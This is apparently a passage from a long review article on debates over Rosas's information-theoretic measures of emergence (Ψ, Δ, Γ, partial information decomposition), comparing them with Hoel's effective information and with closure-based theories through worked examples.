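# Criticisms and debates over Fernando Rosas's information-theoretic measures of emergence

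## Rosas's definition of emergence and the measures built on it

A system of many parts shows emergence when the whole behaves in a way that no part does alone. Bird flocks are a standard example, and the relation of mind to brain is the most contested one. Philosophers usually distinguish weak emergence from strong emergence. In weak emergence, the large-scale behaviour follows from the parts, but in such a complicated way that one has to simulate the whole system to see it. In strong emergence, a property depends entirely on the parts but has causal power that the parts do not account for. Many scientists consider this impossible or ill-defined.

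Since about 2010, several groups have tried to turn this argument into a measurement. One of them formed around Fernando Rosas, now at the University of Sussex, and Pedro Mediano, now at Imperial College London. *Reconciling emergences* (Rosas, Mediano and colleagues, 2020) defines a large-scale feature of a system as causally emergent when it carries information about the system's future that no part carries alone. The paper also gives three quantities, Ψ, Δ and Γ, for finding such features in data. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel had already used "causal emergence" to mean stronger causal relations at a coarser scale, so the term is ambiguous unless writers specify whose definition they are using.

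### Splitting information into atoms

The mutual information between two variables A and B, written I(A;B), is how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B, measured in bits or nats. A fair coin flip has 1 bit of uncertainty, so a perfect record of the flip has 1 bit of mutual information with it, while an unrelated flip has none.

Two sources can carry the same total information about a target in different ways. Let X₁ and X₂ be two fair coin flips, and let Y be their exclusive-or (XOR), which is 1 when the flips differ and 0 when they agree. Knowing only one flip leaves Y equally likely to be 0 or 1, so I(X₁;Y) and I(X₂;Y) are both zero. Together the flips determine Y, so I(X₁,X₂;Y) is 1 bit. Now let X₁, X₂ and Y be three copies of a single flip. The pair again carries 1 bit about Y, but each source carries that same bit by itself.

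Partial information decomposition (PID), which Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, introduced, separates such cases. For two sources it splits the information into four pieces, or atoms:

I(X₁,X₂;Y) = Red + Un₁ + Un₂ + Syn

I(X₁;Y) = Red + Un₁

I(X₂;Y) = Red + Un₂

Redundancy (Red) is information that each source carries by itself. Unique information (Un₁ or Un₂) is what only one source carries, and synergy (Syn) is what the sources carry together but not separately. Mediano, Rosas and colleagues (2022) illustrate redundancy and synergy with eyesight in *Greater than the parts*, a review of the approach. A person who closes one eye still sees colour, which is redundant between the eyes, but loses stereoscopic depth, which is synergistic.

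In the XOR case, the second and third equations equal zero. Since no atom may be negative, the whole bit must be synergy. In the copied-bit case, the same reasoning makes the whole bit redundancy. In most real cases, the three equations don't determine the four unknowns, so researchers have to add a formula for one atom, usually the redundancy. They haven't agreed on which formula to use, and Riedl and Rosas (2026) concede in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* that none of the candidates is universally preferable.

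The number of atoms also grows faster than exponentially with the number of sources, and Riedl and Rosas consider the full decomposition infeasible for six or more variables. The 2020 theory avoids this problem by grouping atoms together. Its synergy "of order k" is all the information that the whole carries but no group of k or fewer parts carries on its own. Most applications use order 1, which compares the whole with single parts.

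### What makes a feature emergent

A system's present state X consists of n parts, X₁ to Xₙ, and X′ is its state at some later time. A supervenient feature V is a large-scale property computed from the present state, possibly with noise, that adds no predictive power once the full state is known. A flock's centre of mass is a supervenient feature, but a frequency spectrum generally is not, because it depends on the system's state at many times.

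Under the 2020 definition, V is causally emergent if it has unique information about X′ relative to the parts, written Un(V; X′ | X) > 0. The definition compares V with each part separately, or with each group of k parts at higher orders, but never with all the parts together. V can't add information to the complete state because it supervenes on that state. The theory uses this definition to try to dissolve the paradox of strong emergence. Mediano and colleagues explain that V depends on the parts at a single instant, while its advantage over each part concerns prediction across time, and a feature can have both properties. The definition also implies that a system with one part has no emergent features, and that a feature is never emergent if it can be read off a single part.

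The central theorem makes it possible to test for emergence without first choosing a feature. A system has some causally emergent feature if and only if its parts are synergistic about their joint future, that is, if Syn(X; X′) > 0. Rosas and colleagues prove this in the appendix to their April 2020 preprint. If the synergy is positive, the entire state X can serve as the feature V. Its unique information relative to the parts equals the synergy, so it is emergent. Conversely, every supervenient feature is a processed version of X, and processing cannot create information, so no feature's unique information can exceed the synergy. Rosas and colleagues call this upper limit the system's emergence capacity. They acknowledge in the appendix that the entire state is rarely an interesting feature. A researcher would normally want one with a shorter description than the system itself.

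Rosas's definition and the measures built on it depend on the choice of parts. In the preprint of their review, Mediano and colleagues illustrate this by describing the two XOR inputs with new variables, Z₁ = X₁ XOR X₂ and Z₂ = X₁. This changes nothing physical and loses no information, but it turns the 1 bit of synergy about Y into 1 bit of unique information in Z₁. They argue that a theory of parts and wholes should give a different result when the parts differ. Their position is consistent, but it means that a claim of emergence in Rosas's sense is incomplete until it names the parts.

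### Downward causation and causal decoupling

PID treats the future as a single variable, so it shows which parts of the present carry predictive information but not which parts of the future they predict. Integrated information decomposition (ΦID) decomposes the future as well. In a two-part system, it pairs each of the four atoms in the present with each of the four in the future, giving 16 ΦID atoms with labels such as Red→Red or Un₁→Syn. Mediano, Rosas and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a unified taxonomy of information dynamics via Integrated Information Decomposition*, count 15 equations for these 16 unknowns, so ΦID, like PID, needs one extra formula.

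Emergence in Rosas's sense concerns the four atoms that begin in synergy, and they fall into two groups:

- **Downward causation** comprises Syn→Un₁, Syn→Un₂ and Syn→Red. Here the present whole carries information about the future of individual parts.
- **Causal decoupling** is Syn→Syn. Here the present whole carries information about the future whole that no single part holds at either time.

The two amounts add up to the emergence capacity exactly, at any order and for any number of parts.

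Two toy systems from the 2025 paper each show one kind in isolation. In the first, the next value of part 1 is the XOR of both present values and part 2 is a fresh coin flip, so the system has 1 bit of Syn→Un₁ and nothing else. In the second, the next pair of values is random except that it keeps the parity of the present pair (whether the number of ones is odd or even), which gives 1 bit of Syn→Syn. An older index of integrated information, the whole's predictive information minus the sum of what each part carries about its own future, equals 1 bit for both systems, so it does not distinguish them. Rosas and colleagues call a purely decoupled feature a "statistical ghost" because it persists over time while no individual part influences it or is influenced by it.

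### Ψ, Δ and Γ

Computing the atoms directly takes a redundancy measure and a great deal of data. The 2020 paper therefore offers three substitutes that use only ordinary mutual information between pairs of variables. At order 1 they are:

Ψ = I(V;V′) − Σⱼ I(Xⱼ;V′)

Δ = maxⱼ [ I(V;Xⱼ′) − Σᵢ I(Xᵢ;Xⱼ′) ]

Γ = maxⱼ I(V;Xⱼ′)

Ψ is the information that the feature carries about its own future, minus the sum of what each part alone carries about the feature's future. Δ is the largest value this difference takes when the future of a single part replaces the feature's future as the target. Γ is the most information that the feature carries about the future of any one part. A positive Ψ is sufficient but not necessary for causal emergence in Rosas's sense. The same is true of a positive Δ for downward causation, and of a positive Ψ together with Γ = 0 for causal decoupling.

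A positive Ψ guarantees positive synergy, and the proof has three steps. First, V is computed from X, so V cannot carry more information about V′ than X does, and replacing I(V;V′) with I(X;V′) cannot lower the score. Second, the whole's information minus the sum of the parts' information never exceeds the synergy. For two sources, this follows from the equations above, which give I(X₁,X₂;Y) − I(X₁;Y) − I(X₂;Y) = Syn − Red. Third, V′ is computed from X′, so the synergy about V′ cannot exceed the synergy about X′. Together, these steps give Ψ ≤ Syn(X; X′).

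This bound holds under any PID that has a few basic properties. One example the preprint gives is the minimum mutual information (MMI) decomposition, which sets redundancy equal to the smallest amount of information that any single source provides about the target. Subtracting redundancy also means that Ψ can miss emergence that is present. The 2020 proposition is about V itself, but its printed proof ends at the synergy of the system, which by the theorem guarantees that some emergent feature exists.

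For example, suppose a system consists of n random bits, where n is at least 2, and its next state is random except that it keeps the present parity with probability 0.9. Let V be the parity. If the parity were certain to persist, I(V;V′) would be 1 bit. The one-in-ten chance of a switch leaves an uncertainty of −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 = 0.469 bits, so I(V;V′) = 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits. No single bit gives any information about the present or future parity, so every term in the sum is zero and Ψ = 0.531 bits. The present parity also gives no information about any single future bit, so Γ = 0. Since Ψ is positive and Γ is zero, the parity is emergent and causally decoupled.

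Under a different rule, the present parity sets the next value of the first bit, and all other bits are fresh coin flips. The parity then predicts the next value of the first bit perfectly, although no individual bit does, and Δ = 1 bit. But Ψ = 0, because the fresh flips randomize the future parity. The two quantities measure different things, and someone who computed only Ψ would overlook this system.

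### The original demonstrations

Rosas and colleagues tested the criteria on two textbook cases of emergence and one set of brain recordings. The figures are the same in the April 2020 preprint and the December 2020 journal version.

The first case was Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on or off according to how many of their neighbours are on. Researchers call patterns that hold their shape particles, and some of these travel across the grid. Each run began on a board of 15 by 15 cells with two objects on a collision course, drawn at random from a glider, a lightweight spaceship and nothing. The team ran the simulation 50,000 times for 1,000 steps each, long enough in most cases for the board to settle. The parts were the 225 cells, and V recorded which types of particle were on the board, regardless of position. The result was Ψ = 0.58 ± 0.02. The particle types at the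 start gave 0.99 of information about the types at the end, so the information from each of the 225 cells taken separately added up to about 0.41. Γ was 0.009 ± 0.0002, which is close to zero, but the formal condition for decoupling is exactly zero, so the paper says only that the particles "may" be decoupled from the cells.

The second case was a flock of ten simulated birds, or "boids", each of which steers toward the flock's centre, away from its nearest neighbour and into line with the birds around it. V was the flock's centre of mass. The team varied the strength of avoidance, held the other two tendencies fixed, and averaged 25 runs of 5,000 steps. Ψ was positive only at intermediate avoidance, where flocks form and break up. At high avoidance the birds scattered, and the centre of mass's past hardly predicted its future. At low avoidance its past predicted its future well, but the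 birds circled so regularly that the information each bird gave about that future added up to more than the centre's own past gave.

In *Improved estimators of causal emergence for large systems*, Sas, Rosas and colleagues (2026) reran the model with the same parameters at three levels of avoidance. The average Ψ was −1.39 with no avoidance, 0.63 at the middle level and 0.335 at the highest. As in the 2020 paper, Ψ peaked at the middle level, but unlike in that paper, it was also above zero at the highest level.

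The brain recordings came from 64 electrodes on the surface of the left hemisphere in macaques reaching for objects. The team trained a decoder to estimate the wrist's position from the electrode signals at a single moment, and used the estimate as V. They didn't use the measured position because the electrodes miss much of the relevant activity, so the wrist's position is not supervenient on the recordings. The criterion doesn't work for features that aren't supervenient. For example, any series that predicts itself but is unconnected to the system gets a positive Ψ, because the sum over the parts is zero. On data held back from training, with a gap of 8 milliseconds between present and future, Ψ was 1.275 ± 0.002 and Γ was 0.049 ± 0.002. Ψ remained positive for gaps of up to about 0.2 seconds.

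A decoder's output is smooth, and smoothness alone makes a time series predictable from its own past. The journal version therefore adds a control in which the team shuffled the wrist positions in time and retrained the decoder on them. Ψ was significantly lower in this control, which suggests that filtering and smoothness did not produce the whole effect. The team calls the analysis a proof of concept.

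### The case for the approach

Much of the theory's appeal is that researchers need to know or decide little beforehand. They don't have to choose a coarse-graining, a grouping of detailed states into fewer, larger ones. The emergence capacity requires no candidate feature, although it requires a redundancy measure and is practical only for small systems. Ψ requires a candidate feature, V, but any supervenient feature will do, and Riedl and Rosas cite recent work in which a learning algorithm finds V by maximising Ψ.

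Rosas's measures can be computed from purely observational data because they depend only on the joint distribution of present and future states, whereas Hoel's measure needs the exact transition probabilities of the detailed system. Mediano and colleagues stress that the theory is neutral between the two main accounts of causation. If the distribution comes from experiments that set the system's state, and some further technical conditions hold, the results describe the effects of intervention, which is how the computer scientist Judea Pearl understands causation. If it comes from passive recording, "causal" means predictive, in the sense of the economist Clive Granger. The two interpretations coincide when the researcher has measured every relevant variable, which is seldom the case in studies of the brain.

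Ψ also requires little computation. It takes one mutual information for the feature and one for each part, so the work grows in proportion to the number of parts, and no step requires the joint distribution of hundreds of variables. Δ requires more computation because it compares every part with every other. This has made Ψ easy to apply in new fields. Sas and colleagues list studies of gene regulatory networks, brain dynamics and machine learning. Riedl has applied it to groups of ten language-model agents that had to propose numbers adding up to a hidden target, with only "too high" or "too low" as feedback. With the group's error as V, Ψ was significantly above zero.

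Perhaps the most ambitious claim concerns downward causation, which had a reputation for being either magical or incoherent. In the 2020 theory, downward causation means that a property of the whole predicts something about a part's future that no single part predicts, as happens with two coins under the XOR rule. This requires no new force and no exception to the laws that govern the parts. A sceptic can object that this is a weaker notion than the one philosophers fought over, and Rosas and colleagues largely agree. They write that their theory is about predictive power, not about whether a phenomenon can be explained from its parts. But this definition lets researchers test claims of downward causation on recorded data.

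## Hoel's and other rival accounts of emergence

Rosas compares a whole with its parts, while Hoel compares a description of a system with a coarser description of it. An engineer can describe a computer as circuits, machine code or an operating system, and Hoel asks at which of these scales causes and effects are most tightly linked.

### Causal emergence in Hoel's sense

Hoel, Larissa Albantakis and Giulio Tononi argued in 2013 that a less detailed description of a system can give a better causal account than the most detailed one, even though the most detailed one contains all the others. Hoel (2025), in *Causal Emergence 2.0*, gives the example of a thermostat that reads 20°C. The exact state of every particle in the room is enough to predict the reading. The reading requires the room to be at that temperature, but it doesn't require that exact state, because many other arrangements of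 particles would give the same reading.

Coarse-graining can strengthen causal relations by reducing noise, which is uncertainty about the effect of a given cause, or degeneracy, which is the tendency of different causes to share an effect. In *Causal Emergence Is Widespread Across Measures of Causation*, Comolatti and Hoel (2022) studied a 16-state model that alternates between two groups of eight states, ON and OFF, with an adjustable amount of randomness in which state of the next group occurs. The current state usually isn't enough to predict the next state with certainty, but the current group always determines the next group.

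Hoel's original measure, effective information (EI), is the mutual information between the present and next state when an experimenter sets every present state with equal probability. For a system with n states,

EI = log₂ n × (determinism − degeneracy)

Determinism is 1 if every state has a single successor and 0 if the next state is completely random. Degeneracy is 0 if all next states are equally likely overall and 1 if every state leads to the same one. In the original theory, a system shows causal emergence when some grouping of its states has a higher EI than the ungrouped states.

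Grouping states never increases ordinary mutual information, because it only discards information. Rosas and colleagues explain that EI can increase because the probabilities are chosen artificially. The experimenter sets each detailed state equally often at the fine scale, and each group equally often at the coarse scale.

Hoel's 2025 theory made two changes. First, it dropped the factor log₂ n, leaving determinism minus degeneracy, a score between 0 and 1. Hoel derives this score from two simpler quantities: sufficiency, the probability of the effect given the cause, and necessity, one minus the probability of the effect without the cause. Second, the theory treats many scales, instead of one, as contributing to causation. Hoel starts with the finest description, merges states step by step, and measures how much each step adds to the score. In one eight-state example, where four states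 have identical transition probabilities, the score rises from 0.66 to 1 as those four merge. Hoel also measures how evenly the gains are spread across the steps. This "emergent complexity" is 1.67 bits for a system that gains most at the last step and 2.07 bits for a similar system with more structure at intermediate scales.

The result still depends on which path the researcher follows, so Jansma and Hoel (2025), in *Engineering Emergence*, extended the analysis to every possible grouping of states. There are 52 groupings for five states and 4,140 for eight. They credit a grouping only if it scores higher than every finer grouping beneath it. In a system with one source state, a cycle of two states and two sinks, they credit only five of the 52 groupings, and the division into source, cycle and sinks gets the most credit. They also used cycles to build systems in which a single grouping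 gets all the credit, because merging states in a cycle simplifies nothing until the whole cycle is merged, which simplifies a great deal. The method assumes that the researcher knows every transition probability, and the largest networks they analysed had 40 states.

### Where the measures disagree

The parity system from the previous section has two bits and a 0.9 chance that parity persists. From any state, the two states of the same parity each follow with probability 0.45 and the other two each follow with probability 0.05. This leaves 1.469 bits of uncertainty out of a possible 2, so EI is 0.531 bits. Grouping the states by parity leaves 0.469 bits of uncertainty out of a possible 1, so EI is again 0.531 bits. There is therefore no causal emergence by raw EI, although Ψ is 0.531 bits. Dividing EI by log₂ n changes the result, giving 0.27 for the detailed states and 0.53 for the groups.

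Hoel uses a similar case to argue that the original theory missed real emergence. Eight states form two blocks of four, and the system moves at random among the states of whichever block it is in. EI is 1 bit at both scales, but the normalised score rises from 1/3 for the eight states to 1 for the two blocks.

In another two-bit system, 00 and 11 always stay put, while 01 and 10 each move to 01 or 10 at random. Half of the present states leave no uncertainty about the next state and half leave 1 bit, so EI is 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 bits. Grouping 01 with 10 gives three states that never change and raises EI to log₂ 3 = 1.585 bits, which counts as causal emergence in Hoel's original sense. The whole gain comes from changing the probabilities assigned to the states. When the four detailed states are equally likely, the merged group has probability 1/2, and the three groups carry 1.5 bits. The coarse-scale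 calculation instead treats the three groups as equally likely, which gives the merged group probability 1/3.

Let V be the group that the system is in. Suppose researchers only see the system in 00 or 11, equally often. V then carries 1 bit about its own future, but each of the system's two bits also carries 1 bit about V's future, so Ψ = 1 − 2 = −1. If all four states are equally likely, V carries 1.5 bits about its future and each bit carries 0.5, so Ψ = 1.5 − 1 = +0.5. The system's rules and EI are the same in both cases, but Ψ changes sign.

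The choice of probabilities doesn't explain every disagreement. Suppose the first bit's next value is the XOR of both bits, and the second bit never changes. Every state has one successor and one predecessor, so a coarse-graining has no noise or degeneracy to remove. Hoel's normalised score is already 1, and no grouping can raise it. Yet if all four states are equally likely, the parity predicts the first bit's next value perfectly, while neither bit alone predicts it. Δ is therefore 1 bit, which is downward causation in Rosas's sense.

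Renaming the system's states does not change Hoel's measures, whereas Rosas's depend on the choice of parts. If someone redescribes the parity system so that the parity is one of the two parts, EI stays at 0.531 bits, but the Ψ of the parity falls from 0.531 to 0.

### Observed behaviour or intervention

Rosas and colleagues made two objections to EI in 2020. The first is that EI counts transitions the system may never make. In the example above, a system that stays in 00 or 11 gets part of its score from 01 and 10, which it never visits. The second, already mentioned, is that researchers seldom know the exact transition probabilities EI requires.

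Comolatti and Hoel defend the use of unvisited states. If causal strength depended on observed frequencies, a light switch's power over its bulb would vary with how often people used it. A system that had settled permanently into one state would have no causation at all, whatever its rules. In their paper, they respond to critics of EI such as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, but they cite Rosas's work only as another approach and don't dispute it.

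They also tested whether causal emergence is peculiar to EI. They applied a dozen measures of causation from philosophy, psychology, statistics and other fields, using three sets of probabilities: the observed frequencies, equal probabilities, and small changes around the current state. They report that every measure showed causal emergence in some conditions, except the system-wide EI under observed frequencies. That quantity is ordinary mutual information, which they say "is not traditionally a causal measure". The results make it unlikely that only EI behaves this way, but they come from one family of models, in which the coarse scale is perfectly deterministic however noisy the fine scale is. The results also don't settle whether states that a system never visits should count.

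Hoel says that the 2025 theory no longer needs equal probabilities, because gains can appear even with observed frequencies at both scales. Determinism minus degeneracy equals mutual information divided by log₂ n, where n is the number of states. If the groups inherit the probabilities of their members, grouping can't raise the mutual information, so any gain must come from a smaller log₂ n. In the example with 1.5 bits, the score rises from 1.5/2 = 0.75 to 1.5/1.585 = 0.95. A defender can say that the coarse description makes fuller use of its states, but a critic can reply that it carries no more information than the original.

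In *Causal Emergence*, Eberhardt and Lee (2022) make a related criticism of Hoel's earlier theory. They argue that its large-scale interventions are ambiguous because the theory relies on averaging steps and on a uniform distribution that doesn't come from the system itself.

Hoel's direct criticism of the decomposition approach is brief. *Causal Emergence 2.0* criticizes integrated information decomposition for relying on mutual information. In a loop of gates that each copy the previous one, mutual information depends entirely on how varied the starting states are, even though each gate is always sufficient and necessary for the next. Jansma and Hoel add only that decomposition-based alternatives to the original theory will probably need to be expanded to match the new version.

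Rosas's position already accommodates part of this objection, because the 2020 theory allows data from interventions as well as from observation. A researcher who can set the gates' states can therefore compute Ψ from those experiments. But a score from passive recordings measures prediction only under the conditions that produced the recordings. It can change with those conditions even if the mechanism stays the same, as the switch from −1 to +0.5 shows.

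### Emergence as autonomy

Other theories look for large-scale features that behave independently of the details beneath them. The earliest of these is Granger emergence, which Anil Seth, later a coauthor of the 2020 paper, proposed. *Multivariate Granger Causality and Generalized Variance* (2010) describes a Granger-emergent variable as both autonomous from its parts and causally dependent on them. In the notation of Rosas and colleagues, the two conditions are:

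I(V;V′|X) > 0 and I(X;V′|V) > 0

The first condition is that the present of the feature, V, helps to predict its future even when one knows the parts, X. The second is that the parts help to predict that future even when one knows the feature. Rosas and colleagues object that the first condition mixes unique information with synergy, so it can hold even when V is useless for predicting its own future without X. A supervenient feature also fails the first condition by definition if X is the complete state.

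*Dynamical independence* (Barnett and Seth, 2021) reverses the requirement. A large-scale variable is dynamically independent if the system's detailed history adds nothing to what the variable's own history predicts. In a galaxy of stars under Newtonian gravity, for example, the past values of the average position and total momentum predict their future values perfectly, so information about individual stars doesn't improve the prediction. Barnett and Seth measure departures from independence with transfer entropy, the extra information that one process's past gives about another's next state. Like Hoel's measures, theirs doesn't change when someone redescribes the system in equivalent variables.

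They also conclude that there is no downward causation, because the transfer entropy from a coarse-grained variable to the complete system is always zero. This doesn't contradict Rosas's result, which compares the whole with each part separately rather than with the complete detailed state.

Dynamical independence is a form of informational closure, the condition that outside information doesn't improve predictions of a process's future made from its own past. Closure alone is a weak requirement. Random noise satisfies it, because neither its own past nor anything outside it helps predict its future. Acer Chang and colleagues' theory of "non-trivial" informational closure excludes such cases by also requiring information to flow from the environment into the process. Rosas and colleagues consider this similar to causal decoupling, but focused on an agent and its surroundings.

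### From synergy to software

Rosas moved toward this second family of theories in 2024. In *Software in the natural world*, he, Geiger and colleagues start from the observation that a program's behaviour doesn't depend on the details of the hardware. When a computer runs the command c = a + b, the value of c depends on a and b, but not on the spins of electrons in the transistors. They ask when a natural system has a large-scale process that is self-contained in the same way.

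Their main tool is the ε-machine, the smallest model that predicts a process as well as its full history does. It treats two histories as the same state if they lead to the same forecasts. They use it to define three kinds of closure:

- **Informational closure** means that the detailed history doesn't improve predictions of the large-scale process.
- **Causal closure** means that every detailed difference that matters to the large-scale future is visible at the large scale.
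- **Computational closure** means that the ε-machine of the large-scale process is a coarse-graining of the ε-machine of the detailed system.

The first two are equivalent. For large-scale variables computed from the present state, both imply the third, but the third does not imply them. As in the 2020 theory, "causal" has its interventional meaning only if the researcher observes the whole system.

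One example is a Hopfield network, a simple model of memory in which binary neurons settle into stored patterns. The large-scale variables are the similarities between the current activity and each stored pattern. The probabilities of the next state depend only on these similarities, so memory retrieval is closed at the level of patterns, which means one could simulate it exactly without tracking individual neurons.

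The ε-machines also deal with the problem of noise, because random noise has a machine with only one state, which marks it as computationally trivial. Two copies of the same process have the same machine, so they don't count as separate levels.

Rosas and colleagues present this framework as a complement to information-theoretic measures, which they say can identify when emergence occurs but not how. Later in the paper, they write that such measures alone are limited even in deciding whether a variable is emergent. But closure can't simply replace the 2020 definition, because neither condition implies the other. A single part whose behaviour doesn't depend on the others is closed, but it can't be emergent in the 2020 sense. An emergent variable can also fail to be closed, as in a system of three bits where, at each step, the first becomes the XOR of the first and second, the second copies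 the third, and the third is a fresh coin flip. The parity of the first two bits is emergent because it predicts the first bit's next value, which neither bit does alone. But it isn't closed, because its next value depends on the third bit, which can't be inferred from the parity's history.

Hoel objects that closure only identifies accurate compressions. Suppose a system has eight states and never leaves the one it starts in. Grouping the states into two sets of four gives a perfectly self-contained description, but the detailed states are already deterministic and the groups add nothing. *Emergence* (2025), a review of the concept across several sciences, finds it unclear how closure relates to novelty, another common definition of emergence.

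### Splitting effective information

In 2026 a group at Beijing Normal University brought Hoel's interventions and Rosas's synergy together. Yang, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Partial Effective Information Decomposition for Synergistic Causality*, split EI itself into unique and synergistic parts. For two parts and a target, the synergy is

Syn = EI(both parts → target) − EI(part 1 → target) − EI(part 2 → target)

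Setting the system to each of its states with equal probability makes the parts statistically independent. Yang and colleagues conclude that the parts then have no redundancy, so the information that each carries alone counts as unique and the rest as synergy. They prove that this synergy is never negative in discrete systems with any number of parts. With the full next state as the target, the method gives 0.531 bits of synergy in the two-bit parity system and 0.5 bits in the system where 01 and 10 mix. These equal the Ψ values under equal probabilities, although the corresponding gains in raw EI were 0 and 0.085 bits.

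Yang and colleagues also show how coarse-graining can turn synergy among detailed parts into one-to-one causation between larger parts. They designed a network of six binary nodes whose rules combine several inputs. Grouping the nodes into three pairs gives a three-node cycle with 3 bits of EI and no synergy between the new nodes.

For downward causation, they take the whole system's EI about one part's next state and subtract the EI of each part alone. They say Rosas failed to specify which part is the target. That is true of the 2020 paper's system-wide index, but the paper's definition of downward causation for a feature specifies the target, and Δ is calculated for one part at a time.

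The method still needs transition probabilities. For air-quality records, Yang and colleagues trained a machine-learning model to estimate them, then calculated EI from the model. This calculation doesn't require known equations, but equal-probability interventions may test the model in conditions absent from the records. Rosas's objection about unvisited states then becomes a question of how well the model extrapolates.

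The claim that independent parts have no redundancy also depends on how one defines redundancy. An AND gate with two independent, random inputs has 0.811 bits of EI, and each input alone accounts for 0.311 bits. Yang and colleagues' formula gives 0.189 bits of synergy. The MMI decomposition, which the 2020 theory permits, counts the 0.311 bits as redundant and gives 0.5 bits of synergy.

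## Does the choice of redundancy measure decide the verdict?

The two figures for the AND gate's synergy differ because PID has more unknowns, called atoms, than equations. Two sources give four atoms and three equations, three sources give 18 and seven, and four sources give 166 and 15. Rosas's emergence capacity is an amount of synergy, so it depends on which redundancy measure the researcher picks.

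### Nineteen measures and no consensus

In *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition*, Liardi, Down and colleagues (2026) count at least 19 approaches since 2010 and find no general agreement on which is best. They checked 19 redundancy measures against about twenty properties that researchers have proposed as requirements, and found that the measures have between five and 16 of them.

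Much of the disagreement goes back to an example in which the sources are two independent coin flips and the target is the pair of results. Williams and Beer's original measure counts 1 bit as redundant, because each flip carries the same amount of information about every outcome. Harder and colleagues objected that the flips carry different information, since one gives the first half of the target and the other gives the second half. They proposed the identity property, which requires redundancy to equal the mutual information between the two sources when the target is the pair of them. The weaker independent identity property requires only that independent sources have zero redundancy about such a target. Thirteen of the 19 measures satisfy this weaker property. MMI doesn't, because it compares only amounts of information, as Williams and Beer's measure does.

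The measure with 16 properties is BROJA, one of the thirteen measures, named after its authors' initials. Bertschinger, Rauh and colleagues (2013), in *Quantifying unique information*, based it on the idea that unique and redundant information should depend only on how each source separately relates to the target. It gives a full decomposition only for two sources.

Opponents of the identity property point out that renaming the four possible results A, B, C and D loses no information, but leaves the target without a first and a second half. If the result is A (two zeros), the first flip rules out C and D, and the second rules out B and D. Both flips rule out D, and one can regard this overlap as redundancy. Knowing only that D is impossible raises the probability of A from 1/4 to 1/3, which is worth log₂(4/3) = 0.415 bits. *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition*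 (Matthias, Makkeh and colleagues, 2025) gives this as the redundancy under a measure based on "shared exclusions". Three measures with serious arguments behind them therefore give 0, 0.415 and 1 bit for the same two coins.

### What the impossibility theorems rule out

No redundancy measure can settle the dispute by having every attractive property, because some of those properties are incompatible. Rauh and colleagues gave an early and influential proof of such an incompatibility, using two independent bits and their XOR as the sources and all three together as the target. Each source carries 1 bit about the target, but the target contains only 2 bits, so if no atom is negative, some pair of sources must have positive redundancy. Yet any two of the sources are independent and determine the third. The target is therefore a relabelled copy of that pair, so the independent identity property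 requires the pair to have zero redundancy.

Matthias and colleagues sharpened the result by proving that, for three or more sources, no measure can combine non-negative atoms, invariance under relabelling and the independent identity property. The original proof used a stronger identity property and assumed this invariance without saying so. All 19 measures in the review are invariant under relabelling, so in practice researchers must choose between the other two properties. The theorem doesn't cover two sources, where BROJA has all three properties.

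The main theorem of Matthias and colleagues doesn't involve the identity property, and it applies from two sources upward. It concerns the target chain rule, under which redundancy about a two-part target equals the redundancy about the first part plus the redundancy about the second part once the first is known. Ordinary mutual information obeys a rule of this form. Let the sources be independent bits X₁ and X₂, and let the target consist of X₁ and the XOR of the two:

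- Starting with X₁, the redundancy is zero, because X₂ carries no information about X₁. Once X₁ is known, it has nothing more to contribute about the XOR, so the second step also adds zero.
- Starting with the XOR, the redundancy is again zero, because neither bit predicts it. But once the XOR is known, each bit determines X₁, so the second step adds 1 bit.

The totals are 0 and 1, although the two targets differ only in the order of their parts. So no measure can have all three of non-negative atoms, the target chain rule and invariance under relabelling. This matters for Rosas's theory because its target is usually the joint future of several parts. MMI has the first and third properties, so it violates the chain rule, and researchers can't always find the redundancy about that future by working through the parts one at a time.

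Lyu, Clark and Raviv (2025), in *The Whole Is Less than the Sum of Parts*, blame the structure of PID itself. They take Rauh's three-source system and apply the independent identity property to each pair. Each source then has 1 bit of unique information, for a total of 3 bits, but the system carries only 2 bits about the target. This "subsystem inconsistency" also depends on assuming that atoms are non-negative, since a synergy of −1 bit would bring the total back to 2 bits. Liardi and colleagues found that the proof of a matching lemma by Lyu's group makes the same assumption without stating it, so the lemma is a version of Rauh's theorem.

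Lyu and colleagues then propose a new rule for adding up atoms in three-variable systems. They also show that no such rule can work in general for four or more variables, because two systems can have identical atoms but different total information. This rules out repairing PID by changing only how its atoms are added. Matthias and colleagues object to any repair that abandons PID's equations. They argue that if the redundant and unique information from a source don't add up to everything the source carries, at least one of the two has the wrong name.

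None of these theorems refutes Rosas's theory outright. They assume that every atom is non-negative, while the 2020 theory requires this only of grouped terms, such as the total synergy of order k. MMI does make every atom non-negative, but to do so it gives up the independent identity property and the chain rule, neither of which the theory requires.

### Two bits that copy themselves

The coin example becomes a test of emergence if the target is the future. Suppose a system consists of two independent random bits that each keep their value. The pair carries 2 bits of information about its joint future, and each part carries 1 bit. The PID equations give Syn − Red = 2 − 1 − 1 = 0, so synergy and redundancy must be equal, but the equations don't determine how large they are.

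The verdict on this system depends only on the choice of redundancy measure. MMI sets redundancy to the smaller of two amounts, which here are both 1 bit, and this leaves 1 bit of synergy. By the 2020 theorem that links emergence to synergy, the system can then host an emergent feature. A measure with the independent identity property makes all the information unique to one bit or the other, with zero redundancy and zero synergy, so by the same theorem the system can't host emergence.

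The disputed bit is entirely causal decoupling. The first part's future depends only on the first part, so any measure with non-negative atoms gives zero synergy about that future, and the same is true of the second part. The measures all give zero downward causation, but they differ on whether the pair has a persistent property of its own.

MMI and BROJA still disagree when the bits are noisy. If each bit has a one-in-ten chance of flipping at every step, it carries 0.531 bits of information about its own future. MMI gives 0.531 bits each of redundancy and synergy. BROJA gives zero for both, because its redundancy adds up across independent subsystems and neither bit has any redundancy on its own.

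There are reasons for both verdicts. The two bits never interact, so it seems odd to credit them with a collective property. Liardi and colleagues, including Rosas's collaborator Mediano, discuss almost exactly this case in their review's advice on choosing a measure. They write that someone who thinks in terms of mechanisms could expect independent parts to provide only unique information about their joint future. But the parity of the two bits also persists, and neither bit alone gives any information about it, so the parity seems to fit Rosas's verbal definition of emergence well.

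### Does Ψ avoid the choice?

Mediano and colleagues give the standard reply from Rosas and his coauthors. They accept that the size of the emergence terms depends on the redundancy function, but say that the practical criteria do not. *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems*, a 2024 survey by other researchers, also says that the criteria avoid the problem of calculating redundancy.

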